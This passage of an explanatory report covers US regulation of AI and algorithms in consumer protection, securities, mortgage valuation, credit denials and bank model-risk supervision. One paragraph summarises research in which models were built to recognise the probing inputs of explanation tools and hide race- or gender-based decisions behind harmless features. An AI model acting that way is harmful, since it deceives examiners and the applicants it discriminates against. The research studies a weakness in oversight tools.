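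The rule bars businesses from creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether that person used the product, or what their experience was like. It also bars businesses from buying such reviews, or spreading them about their own products, when they knew or should have known that the reviews were false. Other provisions cover paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, reviews by insiders who don't disclose their connection to the company, and fake followers.

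The rule applies the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the review. The FTC gave AI-generated fakes as an example when it announced the rule. A review that a language model wrote in the name of an invented customer is illegal because the customer doesn't exist, but a real customer can ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest review.

Fake reviews were already deceptive under Section 5. The rule mainly changed what they cost. Suppose a company has a language model write 1,000 reviews by people who don't exist and posts them on its own site. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, a figure the FTC set in January 2025. If a court counts each review as one violation, the ceiling is:

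1,000 × $53,088 = $53,088,000

A first violation of Section 5 alone normally carries no civil penalty. The FTC can order the company to stop, and it can seek penalties of up to the same $53,088 only if the company violates that order. An exception applies if the FTC had already formally notified the company that it found the practice illegal in earlier cases. In 2021 it sent such notices about fake reviews and endorsements to more than 700 companies.

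The $53 million is the maximum, and a court would probably order much less. The FTC has to show that the company knew, or that the circumstances imply it knew, that the rule prohibited its conduct. The judge must then consider the company's culpability, its record and its ability to pay. If the court set the penalty at $1,000 a review, the total would be $1 million.

The rule also helps with refunds. Since *AMG Capital Management*, the FTC has had to win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent before it can recover money for victims of an ordinary Section 5 violation. When a company breaks a rule, the FTC can go directly to court for the money.

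### The SEC's attempt to regulate predictive analytics

The SEC tried to write a far broader rule. Many brokers and advisers earn more when customers trade often, borrow to invest or buy the firm's own funds, which may not be good for the customer. Software can learn to push customers toward these choices through notifications, game-like features and the way it ranks investments. In early 2021, small investors trading on phone apps helped drive up GameStop's share price. The SEC then asked the public about these techniques and received more than 2,300 comments.

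The proposal that followed, the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), cites a settled case against Charles Schwab. The SEC alleged that Schwab had advertised its "no fee" automated portfolios as the product of a disciplined method, but had set their share of cash in advance because an affiliate earned revenue from the cash. The proposal also explains how a conflict can arise by accident. An algorithm might favor a firm's own funds because it uses current, lower prices for them and old, higher prices for competitors' funds.

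The rule would have applied to any "covered technology" that a firm used in dealing with investors. The definition included any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". This covered large language models, and also a spreadsheet that used past market returns to recommend a mix of assets. The rule would have applied even if the customer never saw the software, such as when a broker consulted a model and then suggested a stock in conversation. The definition excluded a web page that only showed an account balance and a chatbot that reset passwords.

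A firm using covered technology would have had to:

- examine it for conflicts of interest, testing it before first use, before putting any material change into service, and periodically after that;
- decide whether any conflict it found put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's;
- promptly eliminate any conflict that did, or neutralize its effect.

Under the SEC's definition, a conflict existed whenever the software took any interest of the firm into account, even as one factor among thousands, but the firm had to act only if the result favored its interest over the client's. If an automated adviser steered clients into the firm's own funds when cheaper ones were available, the firm could eliminate the conflict by removing the data that identified which funds were its own. Or it could neutralize the conflict by weighting the client's costs so heavily that the firm's interest no longer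 affected the result. A firm that couldn't tell what its model was doing would generally have had to assume that the model favored the firm, and fix it or stop using it.

Firms could no longer have dealt with a conflict just by disclosing it. Under existing law, an adviser can usually do so by disclosing the conflict fully and obtaining the client's informed consent. Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to do more about certain conflicts, but only when they make a recommendation, and the trading app Robinhood had told the SEC that the regulation did not apply to its self-directed model. The SEC doubted that disclosure could work for software that is complex and opaque and may exploit investors' psychological weaknesses rather than their lack of information.

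Supporters disagreed about how new this was. In the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, Gary Gensler, then its chair, presented the rules as a way to hold firms to their existing obligations whatever technology they used. The law professor James Tierney thought the SEC was right, but in *The SEC’s data analytics rule and the “Netflix problem” in securities regulation* (2023) he called the move away from disclosure a "seismic shift". The law firm Dechert, in *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI*, also described the rules as a significant expansion of existing duties. Tierney and Dechert seem right, because an adviser who had told clients everything and obtained their consent could have met the old standard and still broken the new one.

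### Objections and a narrower version

The SEC voted 3–2 to issue the proposal on 26 July 2023. Gensler, Caroline Crenshaw and Jaime Lizárraga voted in favor, and Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against (Powell, *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers*, 2023). The SEC published the proposal in the Federal Register on 9 August and took comments until 10 October (SBA Office of Advocacy, *SEC Proposes Rule Addressing Conflicts of Interest*, 2023).

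Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, objected to nearly all of it. She pointed out that the definition would cover spreadsheets and mathematical formulas. She also thought that the SEC was abandoning the idea that informed investors can think for themselves, and she doubted that it had authority over brokers' dealings with customers beyond recommendations. The SEC had estimated that a firm with simple technology would need 25 hours for compliance at first and 12.5 hours a year afterwards, while a firm with complex technology would need 350 hours and then 175 a year. Peirce found these figures hard to reconcile with the procedures the SEC was describing, and she expected small firms to give up useful tools.

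Industry groups largely agreed with her. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, noted that the vote had followed party lines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The SEC’s misguided attempt to regulate AI* added up the SEC's estimates and got $460 million in initial costs and $230 million in continuing costs. The SEC gave no figure for the benefits. The institute, a free-market think tank, thought the SEC had offered a few anecdotes rather than evidence of harm. The lack of evidence was a serious weakness in a rule of this size, although losses that customers never notice are hard to measure.

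On the other side, the investor advocacy group Better Markets called the rules "essential to protect investors", and the association of state securities regulators supported them with some changes. Tierney made the most developed argument. He compared the software to Netflix's suggestions, which shape what people watch without giving them formal advice, and argued that the existing rules missed this kind of influence because they focused on recommendations.

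Even William Birdthistle, one of the proposal's main drafters, told a congressional hearing that the breadth of its definition worried him, and he invited people to suggest alternatives, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Considering Modified Version of Much Maligned Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*.

On 7 March 2024, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that the agency narrow its proposed rule on predictive analytics (Powell, 2024, *Investor Advisory Committee recommends scaling down SEC’s predictive analytics proposal*). The rule would cover only risks specific to predictive analytics and AI, in technology that interacts with investors or helps someone else do so. Firms could rely on disclosure where it was adequate, and would otherwise follow the existing framework for reducing or eliminating conflicts of interest. A draft of the recommendations had limited the rule to technology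 that is "opaque and complex", according to InvestmentNews' *Panel suggests SEC use existing rules to address advisor AI conflicts*.

Two members could not support this. Cristina Martin Firvida, the SEC's Investor Advocate, argued that if the rule covered only exceptionally complex and opaque technology, disclosure alone should not be enough. Her point is hard to answer, since a firm can't usefully disclose a conflict inside a model it doesn't understand. The other dissenter, Wisconsin securities regulator Leslie Van Buskirk, feared that the changes would remove the proposal's main benefit, which was to make firms deal with conflicts early. Peirce (2024) had the opposite complaint and asked why the committee had changed what an earlier draft said about disclosure, citing a passage that criticized the SEC for appearing to assume that firms could never disclose such conflicts adequately.

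PLANADVISER reported that Gensler then told his staff to consider a modified version of the proposal and ruled out withdrawing it. But the SEC never published a modified version. In June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down a different rule, and in doing so narrowed one of the two provisions the SEC was relying on for the proposal. That made a revised version riskier to write. Gensler left office in January 2025.

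### Withdrawal

Peirce and Uyeda stayed on and were now in the majority. On 12 June 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with thirteen others from the previous administration. According to the law firm Proskauer, the others included proposals on cybersecurity, outsourcing by advisers and the safekeeping of clients' assets. The SEC's withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), commits the agency to issuing a new proposal if it decides to regulate in any of these areas.

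A proposal can sit for years and still be useful, unless the agency withdraws it. Proskauer notes that under the previous administration the SEC sometimes reopened the comment period on an old proposal, then went straight to a final rule. This saved it from drafting a new text and analysis, though commenters had to guess which version it now favored. The SEC could no longer do this with the predictive analytics proposal once it had withdrawn it. A future commission that wanted the rule would need a new text, new cost estimates and another round of comments. It would also have to answer objections to the new version, even if the SEC had heard most of them in 2023. The first attempt took almost two years just to get from the request for information to a proposal.

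Withdrawing the proposal was much easier for the SEC than issuing it. The agency didn't have to ask for comments, because the proposal had never imposed a duty on any company. If the SEC had adopted the rule, it would have needed another full rulemaking to repeal it.

### The rule on home valuation models

Congress ordered one rule that covers algorithms, though in response to the mortgage crisis rather than AI. Lenders often use software to estimate what a home is worth before they lend against it. The borrower may lose the loan or pay more for it if the estimate is too low, and may owe more than the house will sell for if it is too high. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main reform law after the financial crisis, Congress told regulators to set quality standards for this software. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal agencies issue final automated valuation model quality control rule*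 (2024) lists the agencies responsible as the CFPB, the Federal Reserve and four other banking and housing regulators.

The agencies took fourteen years to issue the rule. They proposed it in June 2023, adopted it the following summer, and published it on 7 August 2024 (FHFA, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, 2024). It was to take effect on 1 October 2025, the first day of the calendar quarter following the twelve months after publication.

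Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) explains that the rule covers any computerized model that mortgage lenders, or companies that package mortgages into securities, use to value the borrower's main home as collateral. An estimate that a curious homeowner looks up online is outside it. When a company uses a model for a covered decision, it must have policies and controls designed to meet five standards, which the Federal Housing Finance Agency, or FHFA, sets out:

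- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates;
- protect against manipulation of data;
- seek to avoid conflicts of interest;
- test and review random samples;
- comply with nondiscrimination laws.

Congress wrote the first four quality control standards into the statute. The agencies added the fifth, on discrimination, as the National Association of Realtors' *Final Rule on Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* notes. This carried little legal risk because the statute let them include other factors they considered appropriate.

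The rule is binding, but it gives lenders a lot of discretion. It sets no maximum error and prescribes no test for bias. A lender must be able to show that it has working controls, and examiners can ask to see them.

The discrimination standard also depends on other law. It requires lenders to have controls for complying with nondiscrimination law, so the controls must look for whatever that law prohibits. When the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in 2026, it reduced what the standard requires under ECOA, even though the valuation rule itself had not changed. The Fair Housing Act still applies separately to home loans.

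The rule took effect on schedule, more than eight months after the change of administration and less than four months after the SEC's mass withdrawal. It was already final by then, so the agencies could not drop it with a notice. Even if they had repealed it, Congress's requirement that they have such standards would still have applied.

### The CFTC's plans

Another financial regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees markets in futures and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. On 12 May 2026 its chair, Michael Selig, said the agency might introduce regulations on the use of AI by exchanges and other companies it regulates (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*).

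Selig indicated that the CFTC "may" write rules as AI moves into trading and financial advice, which is less definite than WatersTechnology's headline, *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. He said his staff were already meeting with companies that wanted to build models into advisory software and exchanges, and he expected many tools that would let people ask a chat interface for trading strategies.

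The CFTC has not proposed any such rules. In August it asked for comments on compute derivatives, which would let investors trade on the price of the computing power that AI runs on (PYMNTS, *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts*, 2026). Rules for those contracts would not govern how anyone uses AI. At a forum on 28 October, Selig was still raising questions about who is accountable when software trades cryptocurrency for its user (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). Around the same time, Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported that he was asking the industry for feedback on AI in derivatives markets.

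That same month, Law360's *CFTC Floats Framework For Crypto Cos. Offering Leverage* reported that the CFTC had put forward a framework for leveraged crypto transactions under its existing authority because Congress had not passed a law. The agency is therefore willing to fill a gap left by Congress when it considers the matter urgent enough, so the lack of legislation doesn't explain its delay on AI. It hasn't reached the second step of the procedure on AI, and companies have no text to comply with or even criticize.

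### Why some rules were finished

The table lists another unfinished effort, the FTC's inquiry into commercial surveillance. In an advance notice in August 2022, the agency asked about data collection, data security and algorithmic discrimination across most of the economy.

| Rule | Agency | What it would cover | Ordered by Congress? | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | FTC | Specific kinds of false review and testimonial | No | In force since October 2024 |
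| Home valuation models | CFPB and five others | One use of models in mortgage lending | Yes, in 2010 | In force since October 2025 |
| Predictive analytics | SEC | Almost any tool for guiding investors | No | Proposed in 2023, withdrawn in June 2025 |
| Commercial surveillance | FTC | Data practices in most industries | No | No proposal by the time Khan left in January 2025 |
| AI governance | CFTC | Not yet defined | No | Remarks by the chair in 2026 |

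An order from Congress helps because the agency can't just drop the rule. But it didn't make the regulators act quickly, and the FTC finished its rule on fake reviews without such an order.

Party-line votes don't fully explain this either. Under Gensler, the SEC adopted other contested rules by 3–2 votes, including one on climate disclosure in March 2024. The unanimous vote for the fake reviews rule probably did make it safer after the election, since the next chair had voted for it.

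Scope better explains which rules were finished. Both finished rules deal with a narrow activity that the agencies could describe in a few lines. The SEC defined its subject so broadly that even a principal drafter wanted to change the definition. Redrafting required more time than Gensler had, because his term ended about eighteen months after the proposal. The FTC needed about two years for a much simpler rule, so an agency that wants to finish a complicated one has to start early in a president's term.

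The two finished rules also added less to existing law. Fake reviews were already illegal, and the FTC added penalties. Lenders already had to obey discrimination law, and the valuation rule required them to keep controls and test their models, largely as Congress had specified. The SEC wanted to replace the standard that firms were following, so it had to defend that choice as well as the definition. No agency in these five cases put a substantially new duty for AI into force without an order from Congress, but five cases are too few to prove a pattern.

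## Using guidance and bank supervision instead of a rule

The FTC took about two years to finish its rule on fake reviews, and six agencies took fourteen years to finish a rule on home valuation models. An agency can tell companies sooner how it reads an old statute by publishing guidance. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretations and policy statements from notice and comment, so a small team can draft a document in weeks and post it as soon as the agency's head approves it.

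Guidance often needs no vote either. At the Federal Reserve, for example, a division head signed the 2026 letter on how banks should manage their models. Agencies sometimes ask for comments anyway. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that bank and credit union regulators are taking comments until 16 December on proposed guidance about outside suppliers. The proposal matters for AI because many banks buy their models.

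Companies usually follow agency guidance even though it doesn't bind them. Complying is often cheaper than fighting the agency in court, even if a company's lawyers think the agency is wrong.

The drawback of guidance is that an agency's next leaders can withdraw it in a day. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a January 2020 policy statement on what makes a financial practice "abusive". Although the statute's ban on abusive practices stayed the same, new leadership rescinded the statement in March 2021 and published a different one in April 2023, which the next leadership withdrew in May 2025.

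### The CFPB's circulars on credit denials

The CFPB's best-known guidance on AI was a pair of circulars about adverse action notices, in which ECOA requires lenders to give specific reasons for turning someone down. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires these to be the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. Applicants who know the real reasons can correct errors and work out what to change, and lenders find it harder to hide discrimination.

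The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons for rejecting someone, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It adds that a lender can't use its failure to understand its own model as a defense.

Many lenders use separate software that estimates, after the fact, which features of an application mattered most to the model. The CFPB said in a footnote that lenders had to validate the accuracy of these estimates, and that this might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

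Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, addressed how lenders use the sample forms in Regulation B. The forms list common reasons for a denial, and many lenders tick the closest one. The CFPB said that the list was only illustrative, so a lender whose real reason wasn't on it had to write that reason in. The reason also had to be specific. If a lender cut someone's credit because of the kinds of shops she used, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

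### An example of a denial

Suppose a lender scores personal loan applicants with a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past loans instead of applying a formula that somebody wrote. The lender approves people who score at least 620. One applicant gives the lender access to her bank account data, and the model scores her at 566.

To find the reasons, the lender compares her with applicants who only just passed, whose average score is 625. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts this comparison as one way to choose reasons under a credit scoring system. She is 59 points below that average, and the lender's explanation software divides up the difference:

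| Feature of the application | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Frequent transfers from cash-advance apps | −25 |
| High card balances relative to her limits | −22 |
| Short credit history | −20 |
| Higher income than the comparison group | +8 |
| Total | −59 |

The notice should list the three features that lowered her score. The sample form has an entry for limited credit experience, which covers the short history, but none for cash-advance apps, so the lender has to write that reason in.

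Suppose an employee ticks "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" because people who use cash-advance apps are often short of money. The reason is on the official form, but it is false, since the applicant's income raised her score. She might wait for a pay rise before applying again, which wouldn't address any of the three problems. If the software had mistaken transfers from her brother for cash advances, she would have no way of finding out.

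### How reliable the explanations are

In a traditional scorecard, each feature has its own points and the score is their sum, so ranking the reasons is simple arithmetic. Machine-learning models also respond to combinations of features. In this model, the cash advances alone might lower the applicant's score by 10 points and the short history alone by 5, but the two together by 45, because past borrowers with both often failed to repay. The software then has to allocate the extra 30 points between the two features.

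The table uses Shapley values, a method from game theory. It adds the features in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Cash advances cost 10 points if they come first and 40 (45 − 5) if the short history is already there. For the short history, the figures are 5 and 35 (45 − 10):

Cash advances: (10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 25

Short history: (5 + 35) ÷ 2 = 20

Other methods are just as easy to defend. The lender could start with the applicant's real profile and improve one feature at a time, or start with the comparison group and worsen one feature at a time. For the same model and the same applicant, these give different answers:

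| Method | Cash advances | Card balances | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| Improve one feature of her profile | 40 | 22 | 35 |
| Worsen one feature of the comparison group | 10 | 22 | 5 |

Card balances rank second, last or first, depending on the method, and all of the calculations are correct. The choice of method does little harm here because the lender can list all three reasons. But a real model may use hundreds of features, and the commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The method can then determine which reasons she sees.

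Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, they compared six popular explanation methods on several datasets, including one on German borrowers, and the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into such disagreements in their own work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

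A lender can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues attacked two widely used explanation tools that work by feeding a model many slightly altered inputs. They built models that decided real cases by race or gender but recognized the artificial inputs and used harmless features for those. The tools then attributed the models' decisions to the harmless features. The experiment is little evidence about honest mistakes, because a lender would have to do this deliberately, but it shows that an examiner can't take an explanation on trust.

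The most encouraging results come from tests on credit models by Stanford researchers and FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group. They found in 2022 that some tools could identify the features behind a denial fairly reliably, although quality varied and no tool was best at everything. Together, the studies support the CFPB's statement in its footnote that a lender can use these tools but has to check them against its own model. A lender can also avoid much of the trouble by choosing a model simple enough for people to read directly.

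### The withdrawal of 67 documents

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents, the oldest from 2011, in a single notice. Several of the 65 also concerned algorithmic harms, including a circular on algorithmic scores for hiring and promotion, and an opinion on background screening companies that match people by name alone. The CFPB also withdrew some guidance from President Trump's first term and a 2013 bulletin on car loans that Congress had voided in 2018.

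The CFPB gave its reasons for the group as a whole. It would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It said some of the documents had misread the statutes or imposed burdens on companies without notice and comment. It was also cutting back enforcement, in line with the president's deregulation orders, and wanted to avoid duplicating other regulators' work. It said it might reissue some documents after a review.

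The CFPB didn't go through the documents one by one, so it never explained what was wrong with the two circulars. It is reasonable to object that guidance in general skips notice and comment, but that objection is weak against Circular 2022-03. Regulation B, which did go through notice and comment, already required specific reasons and made no exception for complicated software. The objection is stronger against Circular 2023-03, which asked for a level of detail that the regulation does not spell out.

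The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, replied the next day with *Continued Vitality of 67 Withdrawn CFPB Guidance Documents*. It argues that the statutes and regulations behind the guidance still apply. The lender in the example must therefore still tell the applicant about the cash advances.

The center is right on this point. The CFPB can withdraw its interpretation of Regulation B with a notice, but it would have to amend the regulation to remove the duty itself, and Congress wrote the right to specific reasons into ECOA. The FTC and the bank regulators also enforce ECOA, and rejected applicants generally have five years to sue. That is longer than a presidential term, so a lender that sends vague notices in 2026 may have to defend them after the CFPB has readopted the circulars.

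The withdrawal still matters because lenders no longer have a clear warning that the CFPB would pursue them over vague reasons, and fights over the agency's staff and funding have left it less able to do so. Few applicants will sue over a reason they have no cause to doubt. Lenders that had already rebuilt their notices would gain little by changing them back, but those that were still putting off the work now have less reason to start.

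### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

Guidance has more force when examiners back it. The best example is the guidance on model risk management, which is how a bank tests, approves and monitors the models it relies on. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's letter number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

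The law firm memo Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how detailed it was. The regulators expected banks to:

- review each model at least once a year;
- have people who were independent of a model's developers validate it, perhaps with pay that depended on how critical and unbiased their reviews were;
- have the board or its delegates approve the bank's policies on models every year;
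- get evidence from vendors about how they had developed the models they sold, and have a plan in case a vendor failed.

The regulators did not need to amend the guidance to cover machine learning. They had defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit-scoring model built with machine learning fits that definition as well as a traditional scorecard does.

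In March 2021, five agencies asked financial institutions how they used AI, including in credit underwriting, and how they controlled it, according to regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021). The law firm Troutman (2021) noted that the agencies listed model risk and unlawful discrimination among the dangers.

Banks complained about details but accepted the approach. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that clarifying the guidance, then nearly fifteen years old, would make it easier for banks to adopt AI, but it still called the guidance "an effective foundation" for managing model risk during that adoption (CBA, 2025). This is good evidence that guidance can shape what companies do. The three regulators had set the industry's practice without a rule, and their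 guidance had outlasted three changes of president, while the CFPB's first circular lasted three years. It probably helped that banks have their own reasons to test models, since a bad one can lose them money.

The same incentive limits what the guidance does for borrowers. The current version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models" and gives losses, accounting errors and poor decisions by the bank as examples. A model can predict defaults very well and still reject a few hundred people because of wrong data, at almost no cost to the bank. Examiners can address these rejections under consumer law, but model validation alone may not reveal them.

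### The replacement of SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded several related documents, including the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the regulators adopted both the old and the new guidance without notice and comment.

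| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Almost any quantitative method | Complex methods only, without simple spreadsheets or fixed rules |
| Which banks | All sizes; the FDIC later set a threshold of $1 billion in assets | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Board of directors | Approves policies every year | No specific duties |
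| Models from vendors | Get evidence of development; have a backup plan | Understand the model and monitor its results |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Banks below the $30 billion threshold may still find the guidance relevant if they use many complex models or do business that community banks normally don't. But the regulators generally leave smaller banks to their own risk management.

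The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The regulators called both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to other AI models, including the kind that scored the applicant in the example. If the bank instead had a language model read her bank statements and decide on her application, the guidance would not cover that system.

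The most striking change is the regulators' statement that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism. The FDIC's wording describes the policy more accurately, because the regulators reserve the right, in a footnote to the guidance, to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management.

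An examiner can therefore no longer fault a bank just because it skipped a yearly review. She has to argue that lending on an untested model was unsafe or broke the law, which takes more work and gives the bank more to dispute. All three regulators had already adopted regulations in 2021 saying that examiners would not criticize banks for failing to follow guidance, but SR 11-7 itself did not say this and referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations". Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the new wording should make banks more confident about departing from the guidance when they have a sound reason.

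The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was concerned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI.

### Supervising generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 leaves banks to decide on controls for generative and agentic AI through their ordinary risk management. Stanley (2026) argues in the American Banker article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still confront the risks. An opinion article in the same newspaper, *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves, especially with agentic AI.

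In April the regulators promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including these newer kinds. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published by the consulting firm CRA on 9 July, still described the request as planned. By early December there was no public sign that it had been issued. Even when it is, it will only ask questions. The regulators asked similar questions in 2021 and took five years to revise the guidance, and the revision didn't cover the AI systems that had changed most.

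By June 2026, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced models. They asked whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The reported questions were about protecting banks and the financial system, and none concerned how a bank treats loan applicants.

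The OCC went further on 4 November with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), that gives its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The title follows an executive order that relabeled artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the framework covers ordinary language models and agents as well as anything more powerful. It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, and the uses it lists include credit decisions.

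The framework has sixteen components, such as testing, privacy and human oversight. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, even if the technology is simple. For example, the OCC says a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The framework also distinguishes between having a person approve each action in advance and having a person monitor the system and be able to step in.

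Officially, the OCC's framework isn't addressed to banks. The OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it and says that it sets no new expectations or enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But a bank that knows what its examiner may ask will prepare answers. Nine days after the bulletin, the law firm Morrison Foerster was already explaining the framework's components to clients in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

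Under the compliance component, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, though its complexity and opacity may make outcomes harder to explain. A national bank that uses a language model to turn down loan applicants must therefore still give each of them the specific reasons. An examiner may ask how the bank knows those reasons are true, but the bank's answer and anything the examiner tells it to fix will normally stay confidential.

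## Setting precedent through enforcement cases

Enforcement cases are public, unlike a bank examiner's findings, so other companies can learn from them. The FTC and the SEC settle most of their cases, and companies not involved in a settlement often change their practices because of it.

### How one settlement guides other companies

An FTC case starts with a confidential investigation of a company. If the staff conclude that the company broke the law, they draft a complaint and usually try to settle. If the company agrees to terms and the commissioners vote to accept them, the FTC publishes the complaint and the proposed order. It then takes comments for 30 days before a final vote. The order typically lasts 20 years.

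Lawyers read FTC complaints against other companies to learn what conduct the agency considers illegal and under what legal theory, and they read the orders to learn what it expects of a careful company. If an order requires one retailer to test its facial recognition system for errors before using it, a lawyer for another retailer will probably recommend the same tests. The tests cost less than an investigation, and the FTC is unlikely to pursue a company that already does what it ordered a competitor to do.

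Even critics accept that settlements have this effect. Melissa Holyoak, then a Republican commissioner, wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) that private parties track FTC settlements and may change their behavior for fear of being next. She thought this was a reason for restraint. A small company that can't afford years of litigation may sign an order it could have beaten in court, and the FTC can then spread a legal theory that no judge would accept.

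A settlement is also much weaker than a ruling, because no court has tested the theory and the order binds only the company that signed it. Under the FTC Act, if the FTC wins a contested case before its own administrative judge, it can later seek civil penalties from other companies that knew of the decision and did the same thing anyway. The Act expressly excludes consent orders from this power. A later set of commissioners can also reopen an order they dislike.

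### The privacy comparison

Privacy is the best historical test of whether settlements can stand in for legislation, because the FTC has been bringing privacy cases since the late 1990s and Congress has never passed a general privacy statute. In the best-known account, *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Solove and Hartzog argued that FTC settlements had become the functional equivalent of common law, which judges build up case by case. They also argued that the settlements influenced companies' handling of personal data more than nearly any privacy statute did.

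The FTC began by enforcing companies' own privacy promises. No federal law directly covered the customer data of a retailer such as Macy's or Amazon, but nearly every large company had a privacy policy, and breaking a promise in it was deceptive under Section 5. The FTC later brought cases over poor data security, unfair default settings and policy changes that companies applied to data they already held. According to Solove and Hartzog, its standards became so specific that they resembled rules. Privacy lawyers studied each settlement closely.

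The main objection to calling the FTC's settlements common law is that there were hardly any court decisions in this period. A judge hears both sides and explains the result, the loser can appeal, and later judges have to follow the decision or distinguish it. The FTC negotiates a settlement with one company, and neither has any reason to mention the weak points of the case. In *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, Jan Rybnicek and Joshua Wright (2014) argued that the case-by-case method had failed and that the agency should publish formal guidelines. Wright was an FTC commissioner at the time. They were writing mainly about unfair competition, where the FTC had brought fewer cases of this kind, so their criticism applies less directly to privacy.

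Courts eventually heard two challenges, from the hotel company Wyndham and the medical laboratory LabMD. In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the FTC could treat Wyndham's poor data security as unfair. The court thought that the consent orders from earlier settlements gave companies little guidance, since nobody had admitted liability and the orders dealt with future conduct, but that the complaints could help a company see that its own practices were risky. This only partly supports the common-law theory, because the FTC lists the practices it wants in the orders.

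The LabMD case did more damage to the theory. In 2005 a billing manager at LabMD installed file-sharing software that exposed the personal information of 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers and medical details, according to the National Law Review. LabMD refused to settle. The FTC ordered it to set up a "comprehensive information security program" reasonably designed to protect such data, much the same language the agency used in its settlements. In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw the order out. The judges objected that it didn't tell LabMD to stop any specific practice and held the company to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness", as Orrick (2018) reports. The court complained that the FTC had demanded a complete overhaul but said "precious little about how this is to be accomplished", according to Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects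 FTC Order* (2018).

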